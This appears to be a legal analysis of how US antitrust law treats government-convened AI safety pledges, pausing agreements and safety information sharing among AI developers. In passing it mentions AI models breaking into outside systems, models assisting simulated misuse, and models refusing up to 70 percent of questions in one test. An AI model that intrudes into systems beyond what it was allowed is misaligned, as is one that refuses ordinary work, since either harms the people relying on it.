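Although encouragement does not confer immunity, it can help a defendant in several ways, most of them in disputes with the federal government.

Government encouragement might affect a criminal case. In United States v. United States Gypsum Co. (1978), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors in a criminal antitrust case must prove intent. Appeals courts have since generally held that, for agreements that are illegal per se, prosecutors need only prove that the defendant knowingly joined. An executive who fixed prices because a minister suggested it still intended to fix prices. But evidence of the suggestion might make a jury less willing to convict, if the judge admitted it.

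An official's assurance can also support a defence that the government misled the defendant, known as entrapment by estoppel. In Raley v. Ohio (1959), a state commission told witnesses that they could refuse to answer its questions, and the state then prosecuted them for refusing. The Supreme Court overturned the convictions of the witnesses the commission had misled. In the Ninth Circuit, the defendant must show that an official with authority to give the advice knew all the relevant facts and said the conduct was lawful, and that the defendant reasonably relied on the advice.

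Arnott could not have met that test on the evidence about the March meeting, because the chairman asked him whether the programme was legal and did not tell him that it was. The Accord's signatories have a similar problem, because the phrase "morally binding" is not legal advice, and a company can hardly say it thought it had an antitrust exemption after officials refused its request for one.

In civil cases, estoppel against the federal government almost never works. The Supreme Court said in 1990 that it had reversed every finding of estoppel against the government that it had reviewed. Firms have a better chance with a fair-notice argument, that an agency may not penalise them for conduct its own published statements led them to think was legal. This argument requires a clear statement about the conduct in question. The most useful kind is a letter from an antitrust agency, which gives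 firms more to rely on than a speech at a signing ceremony.

Under the rule of reason, a government's involvement can help a judge understand why firms adopted a restraint. In Chicago Board of Trade v. United States (1918), the Supreme Court told judges to consider the history of a restraint and the problem it was meant to solve. The Court said that good intentions would not save a harmful rule, but that knowing the intent could help a judge interpret the facts and predict the consequences. The signatories could therefore explain that they adopted the Accord's audits after models had broken into outside systems, and that the president wanted something done about the break-ins. They still could not count safety itself as a benefit to competition. If a court found a naked agreement to hold back output and applied the per se rule, it could exclude this kind of history, as the trial judge did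 in Socony-Vacuum.

The administration that convened a pledge will probably not sue over it, which is the most practical benefit of its encouragement. The Justice Department could even file a statement in a private case saying that the government had wanted the companies to cooperate, although the judge would not have to agree with its view of the law. But Ickes's colleagues did prosecute the oil companies, and a later administration may be willing to sue over its predecessor's pledge. The Court also said in Socony-Vacuum that a continuing conspiracy is "in effect renewed during each day of its continuance", so the five-year limit on criminal charges would offer the companies little protection if an illegal agreement lasted into the next presidency.

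These assurances do not bind a state attorney general or a subscriber. Estoppel, if it is available at all, applies only against the government whose officials gave the assurance, and the subscriber gave the companies none. A voluntary pledge is also not federal law, so it cannot override a state's antitrust statute.

### Why a president cannot waive the Sherman Act

Only Congress can amend or repeal a federal statute, by passing a bill through both houses and sending it to the president. Johnson's support for the Accord as speaker therefore does not change the law. In 1952 the Supreme Court held that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress or the Constitution. A president who told companies to ignore Section 1 would need similar authority.

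The closest precedent for a convened pledge also comes from the steel industry. After American steelmakers complained about imports, the State Department persuaded Japanese and European producers to limit exports to the United States. The producers set out their limits in letters to the Secretary of State in 1968 and renewed them in 1972. Consumers Union, a publisher of product tests, sued, arguing in part that the arrangement violated the Sherman Act.

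The plaintiff dropped the antitrust claim before trial. In 1973 the trial judge still declared that the president had no authority to exempt the steel arrangements from the antitrust laws. The appeals court set that declaration aside because the claim was no longer in the case, so it is not a binding precedent. Congress evidently took the risk of antitrust liability seriously, because in the Trade Act of 1974 it protected participants from liability for steel limits they had adopted at the Secretary of State's request. They would not have needed that protection if the request alone had been enough to shield them.

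A president could pardon an executive for a federal antitrust crime, but the pardon would not affect the subscriber's claim for treble damages or stop a state from prosecuting under its own law.

### Pressure from a foreign government

American courts recognise a defence for firms that a foreign government has compelled to act. In the late 1950s, Interamerican Refining modified a refinery in Bayonne, New Jersey, to process Venezuelan oil. After its first shipment arrived in January 1960, Venezuelan officials told oil producers in the country not to supply the company, and Interamerican sued the producers for boycotting it. In *Interamerican Refining Corp. v. Texaco Maracaibo, Inc.* (1970), a federal court in Delaware ruled for the producers. It reasoned that when a nation compels a trade practice, firms have no choice but to obey, so their acts become, in effect, the nation's own. The court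 also declined to examine whether the order was valid under Venezuelan law.

Union Carbide could not use the same argument because Continental Ore had lost no business to a Canadian order of this kind. The contrast also shaped trade policy after the steel litigation. When the US government wanted fewer Japanese cars imported in 1981, Japan's government set the limits and directed its carmakers to follow them. The US attorney general wrote that American courts would probably view the carmakers' actions as compelled.

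A related doctrine, international comity, lets a court decline a case out of respect for another country's laws. The Supreme Court limited its use in antitrust cases in Hartford Fire Insurance Co. v. California (1993). London reinsurers accused of conspiring to restrict insurance coverage in the United States argued that British law permitted their conduct. The Court found no conflict between the two countries' laws, because the reinsurers could have complied with both.

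Courts cannot always easily tell whether a foreign government has required conduct or merely approved of it. American buyers of vitamin C accused Chinese manufacturers of fixing prices and limiting exports since 2001. The manufacturers did not deny this but said Chinese law had required them to coordinate, and China's commerce ministry told the court the same. The buyers pointed to Chinese documents that described the coordination as voluntary "self-discipline", and to China's statement to the World Trade Organization that it had stopped controlling vitamin C exports in 2002. The trial judge sided with the buyers, and a 2013 verdict against the manufacturers led to a judgment of about $147 million.

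An appeals court in New York threw out the judgment in 2016 because it believed it had to accept the ministry's reasonable account of Chinese law. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that view in Animal Science Products v. Hebei Welcome Pharmaceutical Co. (2018), holding that American judges should give a foreign government's statement about its own law respectful consideration but need not treat it as conclusive. The appeals court looked at the evidence again and decided two to one in 2021 that Chinese law had required the manufacturers to fix prices. It ordered the trial judge to dismiss the case on grounds of comity.

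The Paris Call itself would not give the companies that signed it either defence. President Macron invited them to sign and they were free to decline, as the absence of Google and Meta from the list suggests. They could therefore comply with both the Sherman Act and French law. Even if France later sent an American court a letter supporting them, the judge would look for a law or order requiring their conduct.

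A company would have a much better argument if France made one of the safety standards compulsory and the company withheld a model there to comply. American courts and enforcers have usually limited the compulsion defence to conduct inside the country that gave the order. If the company and its rivals agreed to withhold the model from customers in California as well, a French order that applied only in France would not have required that agreement.

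## Vehicle-emissions agreements that enforcers examined

American enforcers have three times examined joint commitments that vehicle makers adopted while governments were pressing them to reduce pollution. These cases are probably the closest precedents for the AI pledges, because competitors worked with officials on a public problem and other officials then asked whether they had formed a cartel.

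| | Smog case (1969) | California framework (2019) | Clean Truck Partnership (2023) | The Accord (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What officials wanted | Better pollution controls | Yearly cuts in car emissions | Compliance with California's truck rules, even if courts struck them down | Controls and audits for frontier models |
| What the firms promised one another | To share patents and, allegedly, to fit devices on common dates | No known written promise | To follow the same rules, in the FTC's view | To meet regularly on standards |
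| Enforcers' theory of harm | Less competition to develop and install controls | None published | Fewer diesel trucks and higher prices | None published |
| Court ruling on antitrust liability | None | None | None | None |

### The carmakers and smog

Officials in Los Angeles began pressing carmakers about smog in the early 1950s. Time magazine reported that the federal government also encouraged the companies to develop pollution controls together. In 1955 the carmakers agreed to share their patents on these controls without charge. Sharing could spread a good invention quickly, but it also gave each company less reason to invent anything, since its rivals would get the invention for free.

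On 10 January 1969 the Justice Department brought a civil suit against General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. It alleged that they had conspired since 1953 to eliminate competition in developing, making and installing pollution controls, and in buying patents on them.

The most specific allegations concerned timing. The department said that in 1961 the companies agreed to wait until the 1963 models to install crankcase-fume controls on cars sold outside California. They could have installed them a year earlier, and some were willing to. In early 1964, according to the department, they agreed to tell California's regulators that exhaust controls were impossible before the 1967 models. Under pressure from the state, the companies installed the controls on the 1966 models.

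Officials had asked for joint research, but they had not asked the companies to agree on a date before which none of them would install a device. Petitioning immunity might have protected what the companies told California, even if it was false, but it would not have protected an agreement to keep working devices off cars.

The parties settled after eight months of negotiation, according to the judge's opinion, which the legal database vLex reproduces. The final judgment, dated 29 October 1969, was a consent decree, a court order whose terms both sides accept. The companies admitted nothing and paid no fine. The decree barred them from sharing confidential information about emission controls or presenting a united front to regulators on emissions and safety standards, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States,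 Inc.* (1982). The U.S. Supreme Court (1970) rejected two appeals over the decree that March. Some restrictions on the companies' cooperation lasted until at least 1982, when the court modified the decree.

Because of the settlement, no court decided whether the companies had conspired. Fifteen states asked the Supreme Court to hear their own case directly, in the State of Washington's *Plaintiffs' Brief in Support of Motion for Leave to File Complaint* (1970), but in 1972 the Court sent them to the lower courts. The Ninth Circuit ruled in 1973 that farmers whose crops had suffered from smog could not recover antitrust damages. In 1976 it also refused to order the carmakers to fit pollution controls to older cars, because the retrofits would clean the air without restoring competition.

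The Accord differs from the alleged smog agreement because it sets a minimum, so a signatory can introduce a better safeguard before its rivals without breaking a promise. But the signatories could recreate the carmakers' problem if they agreed at their regular meetings that nobody would adopt an expensive monitoring system until everyone was ready. That would restrict competition in safety, and the European Commission used a similar theory against German carmakers in 2021. A company selling monitoring tools might have a claim for lost sales. Someone injured by an unsafe model would probably face the same obstacle as the farmers.

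### California's framework with four carmakers

The federal Clean Air Act generally stops states from setting their own emissions standards for new vehicles, but California can ask the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for a waiver. In 2019 the first Trump administration was planning to freeze federal standards at their 2020 level and take away California's authority to set stricter ones.

On 25 July 2019, Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen announced a voluntary framework with the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air regulator. They would reduce emissions from their new cars nationwide by 3.7 percent a year for model years 2022 to 2026. This was less than the Obama administration's rules required, but much more than a freeze on the standards would have required. CARB also wanted the companies to accept its authority, and the companies wanted a single set of requirements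 they could plan for.

In the published terms, the carmakers made promises to California, and no known document recorded a promise from one carmaker to another. However, the companies announced the framework in a joint statement, and each knew what the others had accepted. An enforcer could have argued, as in Interstate Circuit, that each joined knowing it was part of a common plan. The carmakers could have answered that each had its own reason to reach an agreement with the regulator of the largest state car market.

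President Trump attacked the companies on Twitter on 21 August. A week later the Justice Department wrote to them, expressing concern that their agreement might violate antitrust law. The department published no theory of harm, but the most likely one was that four competitors had agreed on how clean their cars would be, and therefore partly on what the cars would cost. Makan Delrahim, the head of the antitrust division, defended the inquiry in a newspaper article, arguing that a popular goal does not excuse collusion. The department closed the inquiry in February 2020 without taking action or publishing its reasons.

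John Elias, a career lawyer in the division, testified to a House committee that June. He said the division's political leaders had ordered staff, the day after the president's tweets, to open the investigation, and that the companies had obvious immunity defences. This is one insider's account, but the timing supports it.

In August 2020, CARB completed separate agreements with the four companies and with Volvo Cars. Because each carmaker had a contract only with the state, it was harder to argue that the carmakers had obligations to one another. The Accord's signatories instead signed a single document in which they state what "we" will do. The four carmakers also sold only about 30 percent of new cars in the United States, which would have made it harder to show that they could raise prices across the market.

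### The Clean Truck Partnership

Four companies, Daimler, International, PACCAR and Volvo, sell almost all heavy-duty trucks in the United States. Between 2021 and 2023, CARB adopted rules that limited pollution from diesel trucks and required manufacturers to sell a growing percentage of zero-emission trucks. From model year 2036, the rules would allow them to sell only zero-emission trucks. The manufacturers thought the limits were unrealistic, and their trade association had sued CARB for not giving them enough time to prepare.

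CARB started talks with the association in the autumn of 2022 because it feared more lawsuits, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Daimler Truck North America LLC v. CA Air Resources Board* (2025). The resulting Clean Truck Partnership, announced in July 2023, gave the manufacturers more time and brought some of California's limits closer to federal ones. In return, the manufacturers promised not to challenge the rules and to follow them in California whatever happened in court, even if a judge held that CARB had no authority to impose them. Tesla and several makers of combustion engines did not sign.

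The manufacturers made these promises to CARB, but they all signed the same document, so the enforcers had to decide whether the manufacturers had also made promises to one another.

#### Nebraska's suit

On 19 November 2024, Nebraska's attorney general and two trade associations filed a complaint, *State of Nebraska v. Daimler Truck North America*, in a county court under the state's antitrust laws. They alleged an illegal agreement to cut the output of diesel trucks, which they said would raise prices in Nebraska as well as in California.

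The complaint also alleged an earlier agreement among the manufacturers. They all signed on 28 June 2023, a week before CARB did, and Nebraska argued that signing on the same day required a great deal of communication between them. It added that joining made sense for each company only because it knew its rivals would join too. The shared date is fairly weak evidence, since a regulator that has negotiated with a trade association would naturally collect signatures at about the same time. Zuckerberg's statement that company leaders drafted the Accord's principles themselves would be better evidence of an earlier agreement.

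Nebraska expected the companies to claim immunity. It argued in advance that California could not authorise a restraint on Nebraska's market, and that a promise to follow invalid rules was "effectively a private agreement".

The case ended on 11 August 2025, when the parties asked the court to dismiss it. The manufacturers acknowledged that the partnership was void but did not admit liability, according to the Nebraska Attorney General's *Attorney General Hilgers Announces Victory in Challenge to Illegal "Clean Truck Partnership"* (2025).

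#### The FTC's theory

The FTC closed its own investigation the next day. In the FTC's *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission Regarding The Clean Truck Partnership Investigation* (2025), it called the antitrust concerns "obvious", because competitors controlling nearly a whole market had signed an agreement that capped sales of some trucks. It doubted that state-action or petitioning immunity would protect them, for three reasons:

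1. All the major competitors had signed one document, so a company might try to enforce the limits against a rival. Even the possibility could discourage them from competing.
2. The companies had promised to follow the rules even if California lacked the authority to impose them. FTC staff called this clause the "Dead Hand Provision".
3. California's voters and legislators had no obvious way to change the terms, although state-action immunity depends on officials being accountable for the restraint.

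The Accord shares the first feature, since six competitors signed a single text. Its written terms do not let one company enforce them against another, though Trump spoke of "policing each other". It also has something like the second feature, because the signatories committed to its controls whether or not those controls become law.

The comparison is weaker on output. The truck makers had promised to follow rules that limited what they could sell, whereas the Accord's reported terms contain no such limit and its signatories face more competitors outside the agreement.

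The truck makers had a serious response even to the concern about reduced output. In a letter to the FTC, Daimler Truck North America (2025) said the partnership had allowed it to sell diesel trucks that California's rules would otherwise have kept off the market, and denied that the partnership had ever affected prices or availability.

Whether the partnership reduced output depends on what would have happened without it. If California's rules were legally binding, a deal that softened them may have increased diesel truck sales. If the rules had no legal force, promising to follow them could only reduce sales. Congress and the president overturned the federal waivers for the main rules in June 2025, which made the second case more relevant. AI developers that agreed to a 90-day wait before any law required one would be in the second, weaker position from the start.

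#### What the manufacturers gave up

The manufacturers told the FTC that the partnership had become unenforceable, that none of them would try to enforce it against another, and that each would decide independently what to sell. They also promised not to make future agreements with a state that let a competitor enforce limits on supply or emissions, or that contain a Dead Hand Provision.

Daimler agreed to report on its compliance within 60 days and then confirm it every year for seven years. It also agreed to let the FTC request documents and interview its staff. Because these commitments were made in letters, breaking them would not by itself lead to the civil penalties that follow a breach of a formal FTC order. They also mention only state governments and regulators, so they would not cover an agreement with the White House.

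By then the manufacturers gave up little by making the promises. On 7 August the Justice Department had told three of them to stop complying with the partnership, and on 11 August all four sued CARB to get out of it. Their settlements therefore indicate little about whether they would have lost an antitrust case. The FTC did not decide the question either, and warned that closing the investigation did not mean that no violation had occurred.

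#### The courts and the contract

On 31 October 2025, federal judge Dena Coggins temporarily stopped California from enforcing the partnership. She found serious arguments that the Clean Air Act overrode the agreement, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Daimler Truck North America LLC v. California Air Resources Board* (2025). She did not rule under antitrust law. CARB asked for judgment in its favour on 1 June 2026, the Climate Litigation Database's *Daimler Truck North America LLC v. California Air Resources Board* shows.

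The agreement contained no penalties, but California still tried to enforce it. Clean Trucking's *CARB sues truck makers for violating Clean Truck Partnership* reports that the state sued the manufacturers in a state court for breach of contract. It asked the judge to make them comply or else let CARB withdraw and recover its costs. Other governments had already accused the truck makers of violating antitrust law by making the promises that California was suing to enforce. The Accord's signatories seem less likely to face this problem, because the president called their promises "morally binding" and the government gave them no regulatory concession in exchange.

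### Real exposure or political enforcement?

Of the three episodes, the smog case is the best evidence that the antitrust risk is real. The federal government wanted cleaner cars and had encouraged the companies to work together, but it still sued them. The Johnson administration filed the case ten days before leaving office and the Nixon administration negotiated the decree, so the case is hard to explain as one party's hostility to pollution control.

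The Clean Truck Partnership also shows that an antitrust investigation can change companies' conduct without a court ruling. Drawing on the investigation, the law firm Paul, Weiss advised companies in sustainability collaborations to reassess their antitrust risk even if a government is involved, in *Statement provides guidance on certain circumstances that could draw FTC scrutiny*. A business group also sued the signatories, arguing that the partnership unlawfully enforced rules the Clean Air Act had displaced, and defending several cases at once is expensive even for defendants who expect to win them all.

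The view that enforcement in these cases was mainly political is strongest for 2019, when the inquiry followed the president's tweets and ended without a charge. The 2025 investigation had a fuller legal theory, but its political purpose was explicit. Ferguson (2025) wrote in *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* that the manufacturers' commitments advanced President Trump's mission to "unleash American energy dominance". He also doubted that companies pursuing environmental goals meant well. In both cases, the administration was investigating an agreement with California about a climate policy that the administration was trying to defeat by other means.

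A political motive does not make a legal theory wrong. The FTC based its doubts about immunity largely on established Supreme Court decisions, and another administration could apply the same reasoning to different companies. Ferguson also pointed to an August 2025 ruling that let thirteen states sue large asset managers for allegedly using environmental goals to reduce coal production. No government had convened those firms, so the ruling doesn't show how a government invitation would affect such a case. It does suggest that a judge may take a claim about reduced output seriously even when the defendants say they were serving the public.

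None of the three vehicle cases settled whether a government-convened agreement violates antitrust law. A lawyer for the Accord's signatories could fairly argue that an FTC closing statement is not precedent and that the smog decree bound only the parties to it. The cases are more useful for predicting which agreements attract investigators, and political enforcement is part of that risk. When the truck makers signed in 2023, the federal government supported cleaner trucks. About two years later, a new administration ordered three of them to stop complying. Nebraska had already sued while President Biden was still in office.

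The Accord's present terms give investigators little to object to, but an agreement to wait before releasing models would give them grounds to object. The FTC said it would intervene when companies work with a state "to execute a sub-regulatory scheme to reduce competition". An agreed waiting period would fit that description closely, except that it would involve the federal government instead of a state.

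## Sharing safety information, joint testing and common standards

Most clauses in the convened pledges are about testing models, warning other developers about dangers and working on common methods, not holding back products. These activities carry much less risk under Section 1 than a waiting period, but rivals can still break the law merely by sharing too much information.

### When telling a competitor something is illegal

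United States v. Container Corporation of America (1969) involved eighteen makers of cardboard boxes, which together supplied about 90 percent of the boxes shipped from plants in the south-eastern states. When one of them asked a competitor for the latest price it had charged or quoted to a particular customer, the competitor usually revealed it and expected the same in return. The Supreme Court found an antitrust violation even though the companies had not agreed to charge any particular price and prices were drifting down. A few firms dominated the market and their boxes were much alike, so a seller that knew a rival's price tended to match it instead of undercutting it.

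In the Gypsum case of 1978, makers of plasterboard had phoned one another to check what each was offering a customer. They said they needed to do this to comply with a statute against price discrimination. The Supreme Court did not accept that as an excuse, and it would probably be no kinder to AI developers who said that safety required them to compare business plans. But it also said that exchanging information does not always harm competition and can make a market more competitive. Courts therefore judge an exchange under the rule of reason, unless it is part of a price-fixing scheme, and five facts matter most:

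- **Kind of data.** Prices, costs and production plans are the most dangerous. Technical details are usually much safer.
- **Age.** Last year's figures say less about a rival's next move than this week's.
- **Aggregation.** An average across many firms hides what any one of them is doing.
- **Recipients.** Customers can use published information to shop around. When fourteen oil companies exchanged salary data through a consultant, a federal appeals court counted it against them in 2001 that their employees never saw the figures.
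- **Concentration.** The fewer the sellers, the more easily they can use the information to coordinate.

Only a handful of companies make the most capable AI models, which counts against them in an antitrust analysis of information sharing. Having so few companies also makes aggregation less useful for protecting each one's data. If two developers send their test scores to a forum that publishes only the average, each can use its own score to calculate the other's exactly.

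The Justice Department took a strict view of such exchanges in two private cases in early 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026). It filed statements of interest to explain its reading of the law to the court, without taking a position on who should win. In the first case, buyers accused producers of frozen potato products of exchanging sensitive information through a service called PotatoTrack. The department argued in February that competitors may be acting together if each shares information expecting the others to do the same, even when a third party runs the exchange. It also argued that sharing aggregated information about the past can be harmful.

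The second statement, in March, concerned turkey producers that allegedly exchanged confidential price data through a platform called Agri Stats. The department said the buyers did not have to show that the producers had seen one another's individual figures, or to produce a statistical comparison of prices before and after the exchange began. In both cases, it said the law does not presume that an information exchange is reasonable.

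These statements do not bind any court, and both cases involved food companies' commercial data, so they offer little guidance on sharing a warning that a model can help make a weapon. But they weaken two precautions that AI companies might rely on, which are sending information through a forum and combining it with other companies' data. Under the department's reading, neither would make an exchange lawful if rivals could still use the information to predict one another's commercial decisions.

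### What a warning gives away

Suppose a developer's head of safety emails her counterparts at three competitors. She writes that the company's next model, which finished training on Friday, can break into a corporate network without human help, and that the April launch is off until her team has fixed the problem. She is acting entirely in the public interest, but she has also told rivals how capable the model is, when training finished and that they will face less competition in April, so a rival that was hurrying to launch in March now has less reason to rush.

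She could have sent most of the warning without the model's name or launch date. Her colleagues need to know only which ability to look for, how her team found it and which safeguards failed. Without those details, though, a recipient may not know how advanced the model is and may find it harder to judge how urgent the problem is. She could explain the urgency to a government agency instead.

The table applies the five facts to four messages that developers might want to send.

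| Message | What rivals could learn about the business | Antitrust risk | Safer way to share it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A security vulnerability | Usually very little | Low | Send the technical details at once |
| A report of a dangerous capability | How advanced an unreleased model is | Low if the model is on sale, higher if not | Describe the capability and the test, but leave out the model |
| A pre-release test result | How a coming product compares with theirs, and how nearly ready it is | Moderate to high | Give it to an outside evaluator and publish it at launch |
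| A planned launch date | When they will face new competition | High | Announce it to everyone, or tell only the government |

Companies can wait to share test results until customers can test the model themselves, because the scores are then no longer secret. Delay is a problem for vulnerabilities, which criminals may already be exploiting, but the most urgent warnings usually contain the least commercial information.

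Competitors' agreement on when to disclose a security flaw can be harmless because it gives everyone time to protect customers, though a similar agreement on when to release a better model could restrict competition. In June 2017, Google researchers told Intel and its competitors AMD and Arm about flaws in their processors, later named Spectre and Meltdown. The companies worked on fixes and kept the flaws secret until January 2018.

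An outside evaluator can lower the risk by limiting what information passes between the companies. It could test several unreleased models, give each developer only its own results, and tell all of them about a new kind of failure without naming the model. But if the evaluator passed each developer's scores to the others, the Justice Department's argument about third parties would apply, and in the worst case a plaintiff could describe the evaluator as the hub of a conspiracy. If several of the Accord's signatories chose the same auditor, they would need to make sure it kept their results separate.

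### Testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models and published what they found. They relaxed some of the usual safeguards for these tests. Anthropic reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI reported that Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in one test of how often models make things up.

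The companies tested only models that were already on sale. Felstead suggests that they may have feared that including unreleased models would draw more attention from regulators. That is a guess, and the companies had other good reasons not to share them, such as protecting trade secrets and preventing leaks.

Restricting the exercise to released models made it very safe under antitrust law. Competitors could already buy access to these models and test them, though not with the safeguards relaxed. Publication gave customers the same findings the companies had, including a comparison of rival products that a court could count as a benefit to competition. Testing unreleased models might prevent more harm, because developers could fix problems before release, but each tester would see a rival's next product months early. The companies would then need to keep the testers separate from their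 product teams and limit what the testers could report.

The Frontier Model Forum, which four developers set up days after the White House commitments of 2023, provides a more permanent channel. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. A single body with its own staff can more easily set agendas, keep records and stop conversations that stray into launch plans. But SpaceXAI is not a member, and neither is any startup, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. With its current members, the forum could not host all of the meetings that the Accord requires.

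### Writing standards together

The Accord's signatories also promised to write common standards, and the Paris Call promises a common framework for evaluation. Courts usually apply the rule of reason to standards, because a shared standard can help buyers compare products. The antitrust risk depends on what the standard controls. If six developers agree on how to measure whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon, each remains free to decide what to do about its own model's score, but they have limited output if they agree that no model above a certain score may go on sale.

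Working through an established standards body could reduce the antitrust risk. One of the antitrust experts who responded to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce thought such a body might be able to address safety concerns under existing law. A 2004 statute guarantees rule-of-reason treatment to standards organisations that follow open and balanced procedures, and limits damages to the actual loss if they notify the government. However, the statute protects only the organisation, not the companies that take part, and six companies meeting in private would probably not qualify.

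Another expert in the same group warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". The steel producers who packed the vote on plastic conduit are one example. Standards that shut out rivals can raise separate problems for firms that did not sign the commitments.

### Does antitrust fear prevent cooperation?

AI companies have said for years that antitrust law makes it harder for them to cooperate on safety. Felstead quotes Anthropic as writing that clarity about the law would help determine "whether and how AI labs can collaborate on safety standards". Just Security reports that employees of leading developers often say in off-the-record meetings that their companies' lawyers are a central reason they do not cooperate more. It also quotes a 2024 analysis in which the Institute for Law & AI expected cautious legal departments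 to block most contact between ordinary employees of rival companies unless the government offered guidance or a safe harbour.

The best evidence that antitrust concerns discourage sharing involves distillation, the practice of training a model on the answers of a better one. American developers accuse Chinese competitors of doing this on a large scale through deceptive accounts. Each developer sees only the accounts that use its own models, so developers could catch more deceptive accounts by comparing network addresses and patterns of use. Yet Chris Meserole, the executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, testified that its members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation. He said that they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it, given existing antitrust concerns".

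Rivalry does not explain this silence well, since all the members would benefit from stopping the copying. But Meserole's two examples carry different risks. Comparing technical signs of an attack resembles sharing cyber-threat information, which enforcers have publicly supported since 2014. Agreeing to cut off the same customers could be a group boycott, so lawyers have good reason to be nervous about it.

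The people who describe this fear often want an exemption. The Just Security article discloses that its writers developed their own legislative proposal and advised the sponsors of a bill in Congress. It also concedes that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may limit cooperation. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, by Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao (2026), goes much further and calls the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. Miller also sees less need for a waiver, because several existing routes offer developers some protection.

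Companies have cooperated when they wanted to, even where doing so may have carried antitrust risk. In April 2026, through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave more than 40 companies access to its unreleased Mythos model so that they could find and fix weaknesses in important software. The companies included Google, a direct competitor, as well as Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia. The project's partners were also to share sensitive information and best practices. Madhavi Singh argued in the magazine ProMarket that such sharing among powerful firms could violate Section 1, and that the group should ask the Justice Department for its view.

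Fear of antitrust law seems to explain some of the companies' reluctance to cooperate on safety. It probably discourages informal contact between researchers, tests of unreleased models and joint action against distillers. It does not explain why companies share so little information about released models, where the legal risk is low. Legal uncertainty can also deter lawful work. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) quotes the Supreme Court's warning in *Gypsum* that the threat of criminal punishment might lead businesspeople to avoid useful conduct close to the legal limit. The agencies added to the uncertainty in December 2024 by withdrawing their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors.

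### The exemption for cyber threats

Companies once made the same complaint about cybersecurity. In April 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC acknowledged that lawyers had been advising companies not to share information about cyber threats with competitors. The agencies said that antitrust law should not be "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing", and that the information is usually very technical and unlike prices or business plans. Their statement could not stop private suits, so Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 20 months later.

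Under the act, private companies do not violate antitrust law when, for cybersecurity purposes, they exchange signs of a cyber threat or ways of defending against one, or help each other deal with one. The exemption covers federal antitrust law, and state antitrust law to the extent that it is consistent with federal law.

If a developer discovers that hackers are stealing model weights through a flaw in widely used software, it can almost certainly warn its rivals under this law. A report that a model can help design a pathogen would normally fall outside the law, because the danger is not to a computer system. The act does not permit competitors to exchange prices, costs, customer lists or "information regarding future competitive planning", which rules out sharing launch dates.

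Distillation is harder to classify as a cyber threat because the act excludes conduct that only violates a consumer product's terms of service. Developers would have to show that the copying involved something more, such as breaking through a technical barrier.

The exemption has also become less dependable. Congress passed the act for ten years, let it lapse in October 2025 and then revived it for short periods. Roll Call reported that political objections have helped delay a long-term renewal. A company that wants to rely on the exemption has to check that the act is in force on the day it sends the information.

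### The Latta amendment

In June 2026, Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, proposed a similar exemption for AI as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would let companies exchange information and help each other deal with six kinds of security risk. These include chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure, loss of human control over AI, and theft by hostile countries. They also include systematic querying to copy a model's abilities, if it creates one of the other main dangers or serves a hostile country. The exemption would therefore cover the distillation campaigns that worry the forum's members.

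It would not cover everything that developers call safety. For example, the 2025 tests of how often models hallucinate do not clearly fit any of the six risks. Companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and that any other purpose they had was insubstantial. Those that received information would need internal controls to limit its use for anything but security.

Like the 2015 act's, the amendment's protection for information sharing does not permit price fixing, boycotts or exchanges of price and cost information. But the amendment leaves out the 2015 act's references to customer lists and future competitive planning, so a developer could argue that it had shared a launch date purely for security reasons. The 2015 act would not allow that argument.

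The protection would be a defence that the companies must prove, so a subscriber could still sue, and a dispute about the companies' motives might last well beyond the first motion to dismiss. The attorney general or the FTC could also remove the protection by determining that the companies were acting in bad faith or were otherwise unreasonably anticompetitive.

Five weeks later, on 23 July, Latta and eight cosponsors introduced a revised version as a separate bill, the U.S. House's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). It went to the Judiciary Committee. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced it in the Senate. Google supported the bill, saying it would give companies "clear rules of the road" for sharing threat intelligence, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026).

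In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had sought a narrow exemption for AI companies. In mid-November, the Chamber's experts were still debating whether AI needed an exemption at all.

The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) differs from Latta's amendment in two important ways. The attorney general would have to persuade a court in order to defeat the defence, whereas under the amendment an official's own determination was enough. The bill would also protect an agreement to delay AI if the companies notified the Justice Department first, whereas the amendment protected companies that exchanged information to coordinate strategies for delaying it.

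## Agreements to pause development or hold back a model

Congress has passed none of these bills, so developers that agreed today to delay their models would have to defend the agreement under the current Sherman Act. A coordinated pause is an agreement among developers to stop or slow the training or release of AI models. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) says that such a pause may be the industry's most valuable safety measure and is also the most likely to raise antitrust concerns.

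### The argument for the per se rule

The argument that a coordinated pause is illegal per se has four premises:

1. The pause is an agreement.
2. The parties to it are competitors.
3. It limits output.
4. Courts condemn agreements among competitors to limit output without considering the reasons for them.

If all four are true, a judge would tell the jury to ignore the test results that led the developers to pause. The rule about output comes from cases such as NCAA v. Board of Regents (1984), in which the Supreme Court said that courts ordinarily condemn price fixing and output limits because "the probability that these practices are anticompetitive is so high". The word "ordinarily" allows for some exceptions, and the Court did not apply the per se rule in that case.

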